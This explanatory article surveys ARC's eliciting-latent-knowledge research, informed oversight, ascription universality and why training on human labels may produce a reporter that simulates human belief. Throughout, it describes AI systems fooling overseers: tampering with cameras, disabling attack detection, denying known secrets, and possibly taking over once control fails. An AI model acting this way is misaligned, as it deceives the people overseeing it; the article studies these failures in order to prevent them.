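# Eliciting latent knowledge, and extracting what a model knows while it is being trained

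## What it means for a model to know more than its overseer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. A capable AI model can learn facts that its human supervisors do not know, and the problem is how to train it to report those facts truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example. It also described a series of training methods that might solve the problem and, for each one, a situation in which it could fail.

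The three wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. He returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, after several years of work on AI evaluation for the US government. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he described his main task as searching for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which predict what a network will do from its internal workings instead of from trial runs. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI.

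The overseer is the person, team or system whose judgement of a model's actions or answers is used to train or restrain it. A fact is latent when the overseer cannot observe it directly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress that "latent" describes the questioner's position, and that the model may or may not observe the fact itself. In their first example, astronomers could only infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed the planet directly through a telescope. In their second, a drone streams its camera and laser range-finder feeds to a human operator. Drone and operator receive identical data, but the operator cannot interpret the laser points, while the drone's model may infer from them the size and distance of every object nearby. Sharing data would close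 a gap like the one between Galle and his colleagues, but it would not help the drone's operator, who already has the data and cannot interpret it.

### Weights, loss and the internal state

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. What it computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, of which the biggest models have trillions. Training starts from more or less random weights. The developer runs the network on examples, and a formula called the loss turns each error into a number: for a network that predicts video, the loss might measure how far the predicted frames lie from the frames the camera actually recorded. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in that direction:

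$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the full set of weights at step $t$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the list of slopes (one per weight) and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The developer repeats this many times, and the final weights are the finished model.

Gradient descent tends to build computations that track a feature of the world if tracking it would lower the loss, without anyone writing facts into the network. For example, a video predictor makes fewer errors if it internally tracks the position of a person who has walked out of the frame. A well-trained predictor may well do this, even though no frame in its output ever shows that position.

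A network's internal state consists of the numbers it computes between input and output. The loss scores only the output and shapes the internal state only through it, so the internal state can contain information that the output omits or contradicts. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* describes models trained to apply a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, and to deny knowing it when a user asks directly. A reader of the output sees only the denial, but the model has to represent the fact somewhere in order to act on it.

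Anyone who holds a model's weights can print out its full internal state, but that doesn't mean they can interpret it. Christiano gives the example of a current language model, GPT-5.6, working on mathematics problems drawn from a simple distribution. An experimenter can measure how often it succeeds by running it, but nobody can yet derive that success rate by analysing its internal computations.

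### The SmartVault

The 2021 report uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record if the SmartVault carries out those actions. A second model, trained on human ratings, scores how good the predicted footage looks. A planner runs many candidate sequences through the predictor and executes the one with the highest score.

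Some of these sequences are simple enough for a person to follow. Others are too complicated, and the owner can judge them only by the predicted footage. But several kinds of plan produce footage of a diamond on its pedestal. The thief may never reach the diamond, or may take it and either leave a replica or fix a picture in front of the lens. These plans all get the same score. This can go wrong even if the planner has no intention to deceive, because it selects for good-looking footage, and tampering with a camera is one way to get it.

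A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the output can hide what the internal state contains. Let $D$ stand for whether the diamond is present, $C$ for whether the camera is working, and $V$ for the event that the footage shows a diamond. For a plan $a$, the predictor's output is a sum over the possibilities:

$$P(V \mid a) = \sum_{D,\,C} P(V \mid D, C)\, P(D, C \mid a)$$

Under plan A, the predictor gives 99% to "diamond present, camera working" and 1% to "diamond gone, camera working". Under plan B, it gives 99% to "diamond gone, camera showing a fake picture" and 1% to "diamond gone, camera working". Both plans yield a 99% chance of footage with a diamond in it, so the owner sees the same prediction for each. The owner cares about the term $P(D, C \mid a)$, which differs between the plans and which the predictor had to compute to make its prediction.

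Christiano and colleagues argue from this that the predictor in some sense knows about the theft. If its computation had treated the camera as reliable, it would have predicted an empty pedestal. One accurate prediction would be weak evidence, though, because a predictor that always outputs a picture of a diamond would also get plan B right without knowing anything. The argument works only if the predictor is accurate over a wide range of cases, including those where the tampering goes wrong. In one variation in their report, the thief's false screen tears after the thief has left, and a predictor that foresees the tear must be tracking the screen.

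The owner could install more cameras and have them monitor one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it. It may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors while the planner searches for ways around them. They would prefer to ask the system directly. If the owner could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get the answer that the predictor's own computation supports, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner did not understand how the theft worked.

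### The problem stated exactly

The 2021 report defines the problem formally in terms of an "unaligned benchmark", which consists of an architecture $M_\theta$, a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and an optimisation method that finds good weights, with no provision for honesty. To solve ELK for that benchmark, a developer must supply a modified architecture that produces the same outputs and can then also answer a question $Q$ in natural language, along with a modified training procedure that uses not much more computation than the original. The resulting model must run about as fast as the benchmark and do about as well on the original loss. When asked $Q$, it must not give an answer $A$ while unambiguously knowing that another answer $A'$ is better.

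The problem would be trivial without the demand on performance, because a model that has learned nothing has no latent knowledge to elicit. The limit on computation matters because a safe system that needed many times more computation would have to compete with systems that choose plans nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to build such systems if they work well.

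The method must also work in the worst case, whatever internal workings gradient descent produces. ARC tests proposals with a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a coherent, even if unlikely, world in which the method yields a model that answers wrongly despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues justify this standard by arguing that a method that works on models of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning or time to find another. The standard also lets them reject bad ideas on paper, far faster than by experiment. ARC acknowledges on its website that the approach may miss methods that work because real networks have some helpful structure that the worst case lacks, so a proposal that loses the game might still work in practice. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, in which ARC offered cash for solutions in early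 2022, described the worst case as unsolved and said that the failures ARC had in mind might or might not ever occur. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

The standard is lenient in one respect, because it covers only questions that already mean something to the overseer and that have a clear answer for anyone who understood the situation. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation and illustrate its limits with a chair. Suppose somebody swaps the chair for an identical one, and a person asks why it looks the same as before. "Because nothing has happened to it" is plainly wrong, even if the swap relied on physics the person has never heard of. If somebody instead replaces the chair splinter by splinter, that answer is still wrong, but whether it is still the same chair is a philosophical question that a solution to ELK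 need not settle.

Friedl and colleagues give a stricter formulation. They represent the environment as a causal diagram, a set of variables with arrows for cause and effect. They then ask for a training strategy that produces a model that can report the value of any variable in the diagram, performs optimally under every change of circumstances, and reports its beliefs accurately. This formulation makes it clear that the training objective can depend only on variables the developers observe, so a developer who cannot tell whether the diamond is there cannot reward the model for being right about it.

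### What "know" is taken to mean

Neither formulation rests on a settled theory of knowledge. Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have not agreed on one, and they use "knowledge" in its everyday sense and represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition and do not expect one before somebody solves the problem. Instead, they list signs that together make it hard to deny that a model knew better.

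In the SmartVault example, the signs that the model knows the diamond is gone are roughly as follows. The question is about something definite in the world, the diamond, and the owner broadly understands how it affects the camera. The model can predict how people talk about diamonds and vaults, including in hypothetical cases, so it has what it needs to understand the question. Some feature of its computation correlates reliably with the diamond being gone, and that correlation is part of why the model's loss is low. Finally, in this case, the model's predictions fit a world in which the diamond is gone far better than one in which it is still there.

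The condition about the loss matters most because it ties knowledge to use. In this sense, a model knows a fact when it relies on information about that fact to predict or act. It is not enough for the information to be present. For example, an encrypted message determines its plain text, but a model that cannot break the cipher does not know the plain text, even if many copies of the message pass through its internal state.

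A model can also use information without holding it in a form a person would recognise. In one of the report's examples, the owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. Nothing inside the predictor corresponds to "in the thief's bag", but a short calculation over the coordinates would show whether the diamond is there. For a model with stranger concepts, the calculation could be very long, and nobody would know in advance what it looked like. *ARC's first technical report*, ARC's announcement of the report, identifies this mapping from the model's picture of the world to the human one as the core difficulty.

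This leaves open whether a model has beliefs in the fuller sense that people do: whether it endorses what it represents, keeps its representations consistent with one another, or is aware of anything. ELK doesn't depend on the answers, because its questions are about diamonds and cameras, not the model's state of mind. The definition is less helpful for half-formed cases, in which a feature tracks theft in some situations and something else in others. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because every method they had examined already failed on clear ones.

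### Answers, weights and training

An overseer who wants to learn what the predictor knows about the theft can look in the model's answers, in its finished weights, or in the training that produced those weights.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions from the predictor's internal state, and reward it for correct answers in situations simple enough for people to check. But a reporter that works out what a human would believe, known as a human simulator, can earn the same reward as an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. In 2022, ARC had already told entrants for its prize that they would probably need a loss that depends on the model's internal structure.

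The finished weights contain whatever knowledge the model uses, and an investigator can examine them without relying on the model's answers. The investigator can run the model on chosen inputs and look for internal activity that accompanies tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* outlines a more ambitious use for the weights: an algorithm that estimates from them how often a model would fail catastrophically, even when no test has ever produced such a failure. The obstacle, which Christiano illustrates with GPT-5.6, is that the weights are unlabeled and their meaning isn't apparent from the arithmetic.

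A developer who watches a model train can examine the data and every intermediate version of the network, as well as the final weights. Whatever the predictor knows about false screens entered its weights through particular updates, each of which lowered the loss on particular examples. ARC plans to build an explanation alongside the model, adding each fact as the model learns it. Christiano hopes that gradient descent, which finds the behaviour, could also find its explanation. This would satisfy the problem statement's limit on computation only if explaining a behaviour didn't take much more computation than finding it, and he thinks that is less likely than not.

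## Why an overseer must know what the model knows

An overseer rewards an action based on the consequences it expects the action to have. If the model knows of a bad enough consequence that the overseer doesn't, the action that looks best to the overseer may not be the best one. Training on the overseer's reward still makes the model more likely to propose the action that looks best.

Suppose a company asks a model for a new refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of a refrigerator. The model finds a compound that cools better than the current fluid. It also knows enough atmospheric chemistry to work out that the compound will destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, but the company's chemists don't know this. Something similar happened without AI. In the late 1920s Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons to replace poisonous refrigerants such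 as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and chemists didn't recognise the danger to ozone until the 1970s.

Some invented payoffs show what training does with such a case. The old fluid is worth 6. The new compound is worth 10 as a coolant, but the ozone it destroys costs 100, so its true value is −90. The overseer thinks that any new compound has a 1% chance of doing damage on that scale, and it sets the reward $r$ to the value it expects:

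$$r_{\text{new}} = 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 9, \qquad r_{\text{old}} = 6$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the model proposes the new compound, and suppose that $p$ depends on a single weight $z$ through the usual S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $z$ is then

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

At $p = 0.5$ the slope is $+0.75$, so each update makes the new compound more likely. If the overseer knew about the ozone, $r_{\text{new}}$ would be −90, the slope would be −24, and training would sharply reduce the new compound's probability. The model's own belief about ozone is not in the formula, so it can affect training only through the overseer.

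The overseer may be right that 1% of new compounds destroy ozone. But the model searches for safe, effective coolants instead of proposing compounds at random, and a compound inert enough to be safe in a kitchen may also be inert enough to reach the upper atmosphere intact. The chance that the proposed compound destroys ozone can therefore be much higher than 1%.

The argument here concerns harm that somebody could have avoided using what the model already knew. If neither the model nor the overseer knew about the ozone, the harm would be an ordinary accident, and preventing it would take more chemistry research. Friedl and colleagues note that developers can sometimes get better instruments and so give better feedback, but they doubt that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable.

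A model can also use its extra knowledge to mislead the overseer. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that earns a high reward whenever its owner's computers appear not to have been attacked. The system searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude there was no attack, and one such action is to disable whatever would have detected an attack. The SmartVault's cameras pose the same problem, and the owner, like the drone's operator, may see all the data and still miss what it means.

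### Informed oversight

Christiano named this problem informed oversight. The overseer has to be able to work out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is. He ran into the problem while developing iterated amplification, a scheme in which people, helped by many copies of the current model, oversee the training of the next one. Such an overseer has more computing power than the model it trains and is more capable in general, but it can still lack the fact it needs to judge a particular action.

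An early example was plagiarism. Suppose an overseer rewards a model for original writing, and the model copies a passage from an obscure book. The model needs to know only that one book, but an overseer that doesn't know which book the model used would have to search all of them, even if it is smarter than the model overall.

An overseer must be epistemically competitive, meaning that it knows at least everything the model knows that bears on the decision being judged. It doesn't need to know facts that make no difference to the decision.

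One possible remedy is to let the overseer watch the model think. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* points out that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the model's mind is built. A solution that assumed little about this would be preferable. In an exchange with readers, Christiano considered letting the overseer study the model's training data instead. He thought this made the problem less hopeless but didn't solve it. Gradient descent has run through all of that data and kept whatever lowered the loss, and nothing guarantees that an overseer explicitly studying the same data would find everything that training kept.

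### When one system knows at least as much as another

We need a way to compare what an overseer and a model know before we can say that the overseer knows everything the model knows. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) attempts a definition, called "ascription universality". He chose the awkward name partly to mark the definition as preliminary. The definition compares a question-answering system A, which represents the overseer, with a computation C, which could be a trained model or anything else a computer can run.

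A's beliefs are the answers it gives when asked. This test fails for anyone who answers dishonestly or speaks another language, but it suits A because people plan to rely on A's answers. C may not answer questions at all, so its beliefs have to be inferred, and Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring them. For example, we might watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is trying to win, and conclude that it believes a certain line of play is lost for white. Similarly, a program that outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, knows in that sense that the number is prime. The main restriction is that the interpretation must not work out the answers itself. A program that prints "yes" to every question doesn't believe Fermat's Last Theorem, even though "yes" is the right answer when it is asked whether the theorem is true.

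A being better informed than C can't mean that A estimates every quantity more accurately, because no system could meet that standard. Learning something true can make a person more wrong about something else. For example, a chemist who learns that a compound is inert may become more confident that it is harmless, when it actually damages the ozone layer. Comparing knowledge instead of accuracy would require a definition of justified belief, which Christiano says he doesn't have.

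He therefore defines the comparison from the standpoint of an observer, for example an engineer who has to decide whether to rely on A. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the observer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^A$ for A's and $\mathbb{E}^C$ for those ascribed to C. A epistemically dominates C if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple piece of information $\Phi$ about what A and C believe,

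$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^A, \mathbb{E}^C)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^A, \mathbb{E}^C)\big]$$

The left side is the observer's estimate of $X$ after hearing the information. The right side is what the observer, with the same information, expects A's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, nothing the observer hears about C's beliefs would make its own estimate differ from the one it expects A to have.

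Suppose the engineer learns that A estimates the ozone damage at 1 and that C's internal computation puts it at 100. If the engineer then moves their own estimate towards 100, because C may have noticed something that A missed, A doesn't dominate C. If A has already examined C's reasons and found the mistake in them, the engineer can reasonably stay at 1. The equation has to hold for every such quantity and for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C.

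Dominance is what makes the overseer's reward trustworthy. Let $U(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, and let A reward each action with its own estimate, $r(a) = \mathbb{E}^A[U(a)]$. Suppose the model chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ because $a_1$ earns more. The observer then knows that $\mathbb{E}^A[U(a_1)] > \mathbb{E}^A[U(a_2)]$. Taking this as $\Phi$ and putting $X = U(a_1) - U(a_2)$ into the definition gives

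$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a_1) - U(a_2) \mid \Phi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^A[U(a_1)] - \mathbb{E}^A[U(a_2)] \mid \Phi\big] > 0$$

So the observer also expects $a_1$ to be better, and would still expect this after learning everything C believes. The derivation assumes that the model chooses whatever earns the higher reward. That assumption can fail after training, when circumstances change. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, because a model that will misbehave only under some future condition may not now have any belief about that misbehavior that an overseer could share.

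No fixed A can dominate every computation, since some computation is always more sophisticated than A. The definition therefore lets A's resources grow with C, ideally so that A is only slightly more powerful than C. In the version meant for practical use, A also uses C as a hint. Christiano's example is a debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. The debaters share weights and internal activity with a neural network throughout its training, so by 2019 he was already considering an overseer that learned alongside the model.

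### Whose trust counts

The definition requires only that the observer *believe* A is better informed. Christiano defends this by arguing that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen. A technique that removes the reason for that expectation addresses the worry, though other reasons may turn up. In the discussion below *Towards formalizing universality*, a reader asked how C might "trick" A. Christiano replied with the example of a computer design that contains a hidden back door. If the back door will work and C knows this, then an A that dominates C knows it too. C might still beat A by luck, by relying on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true, but nobody would have had reason to expect this beforehand.

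The dependence on an observer has some odd results. A debate that Alice judges cannot be universal from Paul's standpoint unless Paul thinks Alice knows everything he knows. The same reader also doubted that a guarantee from a poorly informed standpoint should reassure anyone. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy if someone who knew little chemistry would expect good results from an AI system, even though the system might then cause a disaster that any chemist would have seen coming. He granted that this was a symptom of a deficient definition, which he expected to replace.

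This answer doesn't help much with the refrigerant. The observer in that example is the person who knows too little chemistry, and the guarantee is useful only if A already knows the chemistry that the model knows. The definition makes this requirement precise but doesn't show how to build an A that meets it.

### Simulations and alien reasoning

Whether anyone could build such an A depends on the kind of reasoning that training produces. In most of Christiano's cases, C is a simplified model of machine learning. It searches possible programs until it finds one, $f$, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then applies $f$ to new ones. For A, he imagines a very large team of people who divide questions among themselves and can see the training data.

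The easiest case is a program $f$ that reasons in recognisable steps from general rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The team can check how well the rules explain the data. By Bayes' rule, rules that explain it well are probably true, and the team can follow $f$'s steps to the same conclusions.

Modelling is harder. Suppose $f$ answers questions by simulating, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. The simulation determines a great deal about them, so on some reasonable reading C has extensive beliefs about them, but no part of the simulation is labelled "Alice". The team would have to find a bridging hypothesis, a rule that translates arrangements of atoms into statements about people. It could test candidate rules by checking whether they explain things it already knows about the room. Christiano hopes that finding such a rule is not much harder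 than finding the physics, because the physics was selected for explaining human-level facts and so must already encode part of the connection.

His example of alien reasoning is a forecasting program that works on a square table of numbers. Row $i$ and column $i$ both stand for a yes-or-no proposition $X_i$, and $X_0$ is the one to forecast, for instance that the stock market will rise today. The program treats entry $(i,j)$ as the probability that $X_i$ and $X_j$ are both true, and it requires the entries to be consistent. For example, if $X_i$ and $X_j$ together imply $X_k$, then entry $(i,j)$ cannot exceed entry $(i,k)$. The program picks the table with the largest determinant among those that satisfy its constraints, and uses entry $(0,0)$ as its forecast. If this works well, the rest of the table probably contains accurate beliefs about the world, but nobody knows which proposition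 row 17 stands for.

Christiano thinks the overseer cannot count on a proof that this procedure should work, though a mathematician might be able to find one. Such a proof may be harder to find than the procedure itself, or much longer, and many good ways of reasoning may have no tidy justification. The overseer would instead have to infer from the program's track record that the program can be trusted, and then search for an assignment of propositions to rows. Christiano suggests that the overseer might recognise the right assignment because, if the table describes the actual world under that assignment, this would explain both why the table obeys many constraints and why the program forecasts well. If this single explanation is simpler than two separate ones, a careful reasoner should come to believe it.

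Christiano calls this discussion speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply here. In 2019 he was fairly optimistic about a careful reasoner's prospects, more so than he now is about ARC's similar bet on explanations. In both cases, the hope is that a system that has found a good method of prediction can work out what that method means with little extra effort.

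He was less worried about programs that design other programs. If $f$ designs $g$ because it has good reason to think $g$ will work, then an overseer that knows what $f$ knows has the same reason to think so. The harder case is a program that works even though no person or other program ever represented the reason it works.

A reader objected that the approach depends on inferring beliefs from behaviour, which is impossible in general without assumptions about how the system falls short of perfect rationality. On this view, the interpreter prescribes the beliefs instead of discovering them. Christiano requires A to dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable method would ascribe to C, without claiming that any one set is the true one. He argues that adding arbitrary beliefs makes this no harder. An adding machine could be credited with views on what pleases God, but these would be no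 more accurate than a guess, so any sensible A would dominate them. The only beliefs that are hard to match are those that C did real work to make accurate. The objection still has some force because, as Christiano admits, the most informal part of the definition is the line between a reasonable interpretation and one that does the hard work itself.

### Knowledge in the process that made the system

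Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described a gap in this approach, based on points that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had made at a workshop. Suppose a system deceives its developers, and its internal computation shows that it does. A lookup table that lists the system's output for each input would do exactly as much damage, but it computes nothing that an overseer could interpret as a plan. An overseer that considers only the beliefs inside the finished system would find nothing in the table that it doesn't already know, and might declare the table safe.

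Hubinger thought that something like the enormous table could arise in practice through distillation, in which a powerful system trains a smaller one. The smaller system might learn to propose the new refrigerant whenever someone asks for a coolant, without having any knowledge of chemistry. The knowledge about ozone would have been in the system that trained it. Hubinger concluded that the definition should also cover the beliefs of whatever process created the system, and that making a finished model fully transparent might not be enough if its training stayed opaque.

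Christiano writes in his post that anyone who searches through enough computations may eventually find one that fools A. His remedy is to require A to dominate the whole process, including the search. Gradient descent is such a search, which is one reason to watch training as well as inspect the result. The Alignment Research Center gives another reason, that a model's weights could hide their structure from anyone who saw only the final version.

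### How much the overseer needs to know

Christiano said that an overseer has to know the facts the model knows, which is less demanding than fully understanding the model. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It saves a lot of work compared with choosing the line by hand, but it probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't. Knowing what the model knows is still a large demand when the model has learned chemistry from millions of documents.

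The overseer might also need to know less if it had help, because it may be enough to recognise the danger once somebody points it out. A second AI system could mention ozone, and the company's chemists could then check the reaction in a laboratory. *Returning to ARC* says this stops working once people who have only untrusted advice cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when they are shown it. Christiano reports that even optimists about monitoring typically expect this to happen eventually, and that nobody knows when. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. For weaker systems that people can still check, the full requirement may be stricter than necessary.

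A cautious overseer could simply refuse whatever it doesn't understand. The invented payoffs from earlier give an idea of what this would cost:

| What the overseer does | Average value if 1 new compound in 100 is harmful | Value if the search has picked a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Approves any promising compound | 9 | −90 |
| Refuses every new compound | 6 | 6 |
| Knows what the model knows | 9.96 | 6 |

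An overseer that refuses scores about 4 points lower on average than a fully informed one, which approves the 99 harmless compounds and keeps the old fluid in the remaining case. Refusing is still far better than approving a compound that the search picked because it looked good, so an overseer that cannot learn what the model knows should often refuse. The lost points may not matter for a single decision that could be catastrophic. Christiano's main objection is that refusing makes a developer less competitive. If another developer's model can act on good predictions that a cautious overseer cannot verify, the cautious developer's system will be less useful, and the gap will grow as the models improve.

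Christiano also doubted that an overseer could apply refusal cleanly, because nearly every action has some consequences that people understand and others that they don't. A sensible overseer can also hardly avoid accepting some actions because similar ones seemed to work before, but those earlier actions may have gone wrong in ways nobody noticed. A reader suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of an action if the idea had been its own. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work. Someone who accepts the top result of a powerful search does not have that understanding.

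Christiano pointed out that if an informed overseer needs ten times as much computation to judge an action as the model needs to propose one, the overseer can feasibly judge fewer than one action in ten. He thought this could be acceptable, because even a tenfold slowdown might be less of a drawback than giving up training by reward altogether.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders proposed a way for an overseer to manage with much less knowledge. The overseer needs only a method that detects a forbidden action with a probability above zero, and a penalty that grows as that probability shrinks. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham's rule that a punishment must be more severe the less certain it is. Suppose a spot check would expose the harmful refrigerant once in a thousand times. With a reward of 9 when the check misses it and a penalty of 9,000 when the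 check catches it, the expected reward is $0.999 \times 9 - 0.001 \times 9000 = -0.009$, and a model that knows the compound is harmful does better with the old fluid. But training teaches a model through the rewards it actually receives, and a model that proposed the compound 500 times would have about a 61% chance of never being penalized. If none of the overseer's checks has anything to do with ozone, the probability of detection is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter the model.

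The overseer could also reward the model for revealing what the overseer is missing. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses Christiano's suggestion that the model explain each action and earn a bonus for how informative the explanation is. This is difficult when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. In the refrigerant case, with a bonus of up to 2, the old fluid with a full explanation earns 8, the new compound with a full explanation earns −88, and the new compound with no explanation earns 9. A bonus of more than 3 would make the old fluid the better choice, provided that the overseer can tell a full explanation from a partial one. But a long, accurate account of how well the new compound absorbs heat might earn nearly the whole bonus without mentioning ozone, because the overseer who scores it doesn't know that anything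 is missing.

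## Why rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honest ones

An overseer who cannot tell whether the diamond is in the vault can still judge easier cases, and the simplest training method for ELK relies on this. The developer attaches a reporter to the SmartVault's predictor, collects questions that people can answer with confidence, and rewards the reporter for matching their answers. The developer hopes the reporter will also correctly answer questions that are too hard for people.

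Christiano and colleagues use this method as their baseline. Their reporter is a second output of the predictor's own network, sharing the layers that work out what is happening and adding a few to turn the result into an answer. To get trustworthy labels, the developer lets a weak AI system operate the vault. People can follow its plans from the footage and the list of actions, and any tampering with a sensor is clumsy enough for them to notice. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the baseline would work, because the predictor already has to understand the scene and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words.

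### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the baseline could fail, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the predictor and people both reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities for each link. The predictor sets the variables for the early footage and the planned actions to their known values, then calculates the probability of each value of the other variables, including those for the later footage. People do the same with a different and probably much smaller net.

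Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into the variables that people use, so it gives the answer a person should believe given all of that information. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and gives the answer that a person who saw them would believe.

In the training cases people see what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree once a stronger planner finds a way to put a fake picture in front of the camera. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. A planner that relies on the human simulator's answers will keep choosing such plans.

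Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 clips and in 50 of them mistake a reflection for the diamond. A direct translator attached to an accurate predictor will be marked wrong on those 50, while a human simulator that has learned how reflections fool people will be marked right on all 10,000, so training favours the simulator.

### Better labels

ARC's builder and breaker start from this failure. Each time the builder proposes a method, the breaker describes how the predictor and the people might reason and what bad reporter training could then produce. The builder can ask for more detail of this description and wins by finding a contradiction in it.

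One fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. But training could also produce a reporter that imitates a thorough person who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label the operator can supply, but would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

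*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to give the labeller a similar advantage when training an honest persona in a language model. The model that writes the training data sees both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions, and which response each produced. A reviewer who reads only the response lacks this information, so a persona that imitates such a reviewer would do badly. But a persona that imitates someone who had seen the instructions could still do well, and the data cover only facts that the developers arranged themselves.

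AI assistants could also help people label harder cases by teaching them more physics. Christiano and colleagues object that this might take too much computation. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training the second could take far more computation than the first, which would exceed ELK's limit on computation. They also considered imitative generalisation, a search for the human-readable account of the world that predicts best, but the best account might no longer include diamonds at all.

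### Penalising the human simulator

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, the developer can add a penalty that depends on how a reporter $R$ works, known as a regulariser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(R) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R)$$

Here $\Omega(R)$ measures a structural feature of the reporter, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, training favors the one with the smaller $\Omega$. The difficulty is finding a feature that always gives the direct translator the smaller $\Omega$.

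A penalty on complexity seems to favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a method for reasoning with it, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The developer could strengthen this effect by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is.

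The counterexample is a bigger predictor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10 million units to describe. This figure is the same for any predictor because it depends only on people. The direct translator might take 1 million units for a predictor that represents the world as solid objects, but 50 million for one that represents it as atoms or fields, because many layers of definition separate those variables from "a person in the room". In the second case, the penalty would select the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They add that existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make translation difficult.

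*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* warns against a weaker version of this argument. "Predict what people think" is a short instruction, but a reporter that follows it still has to learn to reason as people do. If the labels are perfect, it isn't obvious why training would add the step of predicting people when the reporter could reason directly to the answer. The post accepts that imitation becomes more likely as the labels reflect more human bias, and that a direct translator may be much more complex than a human simulator. ARC's counterexample uses this second possibility.

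A direct translator might need less computation time than a human simulator, because it might simply look up the answer, while the simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question. But if the predictor's net has $10^{13}$ variables, doing even something trivial with each of them takes a lot of computation. The direct translator can, however, reuse the results of reasoning the predictor has already done, and this may save more computation as the predictor grows.

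The breaker answers that human reasoning about the training cases may take little computation. Some problems are hard for any reasoner, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but those would defeat the direct translator too and so give it no advantage. The developer would need training questions that take a human simulator a lot of computation and a direct translator only a little. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might construct such a set, and they considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

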